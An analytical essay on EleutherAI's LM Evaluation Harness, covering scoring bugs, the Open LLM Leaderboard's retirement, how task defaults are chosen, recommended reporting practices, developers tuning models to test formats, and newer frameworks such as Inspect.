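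Using one program for every model does not guarantee a fair ranking, because a fault in the program can lower some models' scores more than others. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* recounts that Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions in February 2025 after finding that its evaluator had rejected correct answers to MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, because of their formatting. The average score on that benchmark rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes* list a change to prompts and answer parsing that had a much larger effect on one model, raising Orca 2 from 0% to 42% on one version of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

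The Hugging Face user burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's retirement on 14 March 2025, and the company's evaluation team now lists it among its archived projects. Burtenshaw recommended several specialized leaderboards run by other groups and thought it healthier to share the work than to rely on one company. Another user replied that the remaining leaderboards mostly showed large providers' models and left small developers with nothing to compare their own models with. This user had a stake in the matter, having claimed to have made the leaderboard's top model based on Mistral 7B, but small developers did lose a source of independent scores. They can still run the leaderboard's tasks, which remain in the harness, but they would be grading their own models.

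Evidence of wider adoption is less exact. According to Ecosyste.ms, the harness's GitHub repository had 9,961 stars and 2,670 forks on 1 September 2025. GitHub users star projects they like or want to find again. The project's package page, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, reports use in hundreds of papers and inside dozens of organizations, including NVIDIA and Cohere. In November 2026 the page still called the harness the leaderboard's backend, more than a year after the leaderboard closed, so its usage figures may also be out of date.

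Biderman and colleagues believe that naming a harness task and the version of the code has become a de facto reporting standard among researchers. This saves space in a paper, and readers can look up the prompt and scoring rule. However, the package page warns that vLLM, a program for running models quickly, occasionally produces different output from Hugging Face's library, which the project treats as the reference. Two people can cite the same task and version and still get slightly different scores.

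### How the developers choose the defaults

The harness's developers do not tell users which benchmarks matter. Biderman and colleagues contrast this with HELM and another program, OpenCompass, which prescribe particular benchmarks. They do have firm views on how to run a given benchmark, and they choose each task's default settings in this order:

1. If the people who train language models widely agree on a procedure, use it.
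2. If there is a clear official implementation, use that.
3. If the people who evaluate models widely agree on a procedure, use it.
4. If several implementations are common, choose among them, preferring those in papers about training models.

The package page calls these "guidelines and not rules". They give model trainers' scoring methods priority over those of a benchmark's own authors. If a benchmark's official code asks the model for a letter, but the large laboratories all score the full text of each answer, the harness would score the full text.

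Biderman and colleagues give four reasons for this. In their experience, trainers are harder to persuade to adopt a standard than evaluators are. Many trainers also withhold the models they report on, so anyone who wants a consistent comparison has to copy their methods. Trainers get first access to new models and tend to know the most productive ways to test them. Because they have so much influence in the field, many users will follow them whatever the harness does.

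Only the third of these is a reason to think the trainers' method measures a model better. The others amount to saying that the harness should use the trainers' method because its developers cannot decide which method the trainers use. The package page also gives a practical reason, which is that people will compare scores from different papers even though the developers discourage it, and those comparisons do less harm if the harness uses the same procedure as the papers.

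The policy makes more results comparable, but it also lets companies influence how their own models are tested. Biderman and colleagues themselves write that model developers are under pressure to choose flattering prompts. Requiring wide agreement keeps one company from imposing a prompt that suits only its own model, but it doesn't prevent a convention that suits most large developers and puts everyone else at a disadvantage. This may be happening with ARC. OpenAI's cloze format was once the usual choice, but the LM Evaluation Harness page *Prompt Formats*, written for the coming version 0.5, lists ARC among the benchmarks best suited to lettered options. That change would hurt models such as GPT-NeoX-20B.

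The tasks for Meta's Llama models are an example of this policy. EleutherAI's *Recent Releases of lm-eval* describes new variants of ARC Challenge, MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) that follow Llama's evaluation standards. These are separate tasks, so a tester can use them to check Meta's figures without changing the default for anyone else. The main risk is that someone will compare a Llama model's score on one of these variants with another model's score on the ordinary version.

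A later change to HumanEval, the programming test, is harder to judge. Contributors brought the harness's result for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct into line with the official score in a pull request labelled a bug fix in its title. A mismatch with a published score can expose a bug, as it did when the first LLaMA models scored too low on MMLU. But a developer's score can also be high because the developer chose favourable settings. If contributors treat that score as correct, they may build those settings into a test used for other models.

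### What the paper recommends

Biderman and colleagues ask researchers to release the exact code behind their scores. If they cannot, the paper asks them to publish at least their prompts and settings, and to report how much effort they spent improving the prompts and which models they used to do it. If a team tries fifty prompts on its own model and then tests a rival model with the best one, the comparison favours the team's model even though both received the same prompt. The paper also calls for a common checklist of what every evaluation should report.

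The developers also object to copying scores from one technical report into another. It is safer to run every model again with the same code, but outsiders cannot use the harness on a model that a company keeps private. Meta's first LLaMA paper had to take its figures for Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla from those companies' reports because neither model was public.

When outsiders can run the models, shared evaluation code saves a lot of work. Almost every question in ARC has four options, but one has five. Three HumanEval problems lack the example tests that all the others have. A team that writes its own evaluation code has to find such oddities itself. With a shared harness, one person can handle them for all users, though any mistake in the shared code would affect their results too.

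The paper reproduces an example about uncertainty from a 2024 blog post by Lukošiūtė. The example compares OpenAI and Anthropic models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, first with a single run and then with confidence intervals from ten runs. The two charts lead to very different conclusions about which models are better. The harness prints a standard error by default to encourage authors to report one, but before version 0.4.2 this figure was too large for groups of tasks such as MMLU, which could make a real difference between two models look like chance.

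The remaining advice is to read a model's answers before interpreting its score, and to test models in conditions closer to their actual use. The harness saves outputs, which makes it easy to read the answers, but it can do little to recreate actual use because most of its benchmarks resemble written exams.

Some of the reporting the paper asks for has begun elsewhere. EvalEval, a project that keeps a shared record of evaluation results, accepts scores from both developers and independent testers and links them to fuller records of how the tests were run. Results that an organization submits through its own Hugging Face account get a "verified" checkmark. The checkmark usefully confirms who submitted the results, but a company can still get one for flattering results about its own model.

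### Tuning to the test

A popular standard also gives developers a reason to tailor their models to it. Biderman and colleagues report that some developers fine-tuned their models to match the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, including the separator tokens (characters, such as line breaks, that divide the parts of a prompt) in particular versions of the harness. Training on the exact format can raise a model's score without teaching it anything about the subject. Biderman and colleagues don't estimate how many developers did this or how much their scores rose.

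Critics at the research firm SemiAnalysis went further and accused Hugging Face of misleading open-source developers. Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* rejected the charge and argued that open models were making real progress. Both sides could be partly right, since a model can improve and also be tuned to the test, and its leaderboard score would not show how much of the gain came from each.

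Hugging Face responded by moving the leaderboard to six harder benchmarks in June 2024, including GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, a more difficult successor to MMLU. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an account of the overhaul, notes that scores on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard correlate well with results from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. This is some evidence that the benchmarks measure qualities people notice. Biderman and colleagues, however, write that the Arena's rankings frequently diverge from those of standard benchmarks. Both findings can be true, because the two methods will agree on the order of models that differ greatly in quality but can still disagree about models that are close together, which are the ones someone choosing a model is most likely to be comparing.

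New questions help only until developers start to optimize for them too. Changing the layout takes less work. With the format system planned for version 0.5, a tester can replace lettered options with numbered ones or change the separators in a line or two. Scores should fall little for models that are competent in the subject and more for those that depend on a familiar layout. This check would not detect a model that had seen the questions and answers in training. To guard against that, companies such as Vals AI and Scale AI use proprietary tests, which outsiders cannot inspect or repeat.

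None of these measures shows whether a good multiple-choice score predicts good behaviour in use. Biderman and colleagues cite two studies in which safety-trained models looked less biased on benchmarks but amplified biases in practical settings such as medicine. They also note that many people who work with language models trust their impression from an hour's use as much as any benchmark. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) reports that MMLU scores had passed 91% by February 2026. It adds, based on users' reports rather than a controlled comparison, that some models with excellent scores still cannot reliably browse the web or complete multi-step tasks.

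When the best models all score above 90% on a benchmark, careful standardization does little to separate them. The benchmark may still help compare smaller models, or one model at different stages of training, and the harness can load partly trained models.

### Recent releases and other frameworks

Models that reason at length before they answer are also hard for the harness to score. Such a model may consider options A and C before settling on B, and a program that searches the whole text for a letter may pick the wrong one. In July 2025 EleutherAI added a setting that specifies which marker ends the reasoning, so that the harness can discard everything before the final answer. Ranking the options by log-likelihood is a poor substitute for extracting the final answer, because it scores them without letting the model reason first.

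Later releases mostly made the software easier to install and maintain. Version 0.4.10 separated the core program from the backends and fixed a stray space in the MMLU-Pro task. EleutherAI published version 0.4.12 on 11 May 2026. Its archived record still names Phang among the creators, but that credit is repeated from release to release and does not indicate new work by him. Version 0.4.13 followed in August and was still the latest on 20 November 2026. Version 0.5 had documentation by that date but was not yet on the package page. EleutherAI says that existing task files will work in version 0.5 without modification, which should prevent a split like the one the BigScience fork caused.

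The harness now has several competitors besides HELM, including lighteval, which Hugging Face maintains. OLMES, an evaluation standard that Gu and colleagues proposed in 2024, deals with the same differences between prompt formats. Biderman and colleagues consider their own results consistent with Gu's.

Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, now has an important role at Hugging Face. In February 2026 the company launched Community Evals, which lets a benchmark's dataset page host a leaderboard and collect scores from models' pages. The benchmark's owners describe how to run it in a file based on Inspect's format, as InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) explains. Each benchmark can name exactly one evaluation framework, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*. This reverses the harness's order of priority,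 since a benchmark's publishers decide how to run it and model developers are expected to follow.

Inspect can also run agent benchmarks, in which a model uses tools and works through a task in many steps. According to the documentation for *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, users can run Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro through an add-on package. Such tests need a working computer environment and a record of what the model did there. The harness's basic requests, for text or probabilities, are much simpler.

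Developers of open models have moved in the same direction. When the Korean company Upstage released its open-weight model Solar Open 2 in July 2026, it led with the model's performance on agent benchmarks. Upstage's *Solar Open 2* page presents the model as a specialist in office work, long documents and coding. This is only one release, and it is unclear how common the practice is or how many new open models still come with harness scores. A developer may well use the harness throughout training but advertise only the agent results, which would leave the harness scores out of public comparisons.
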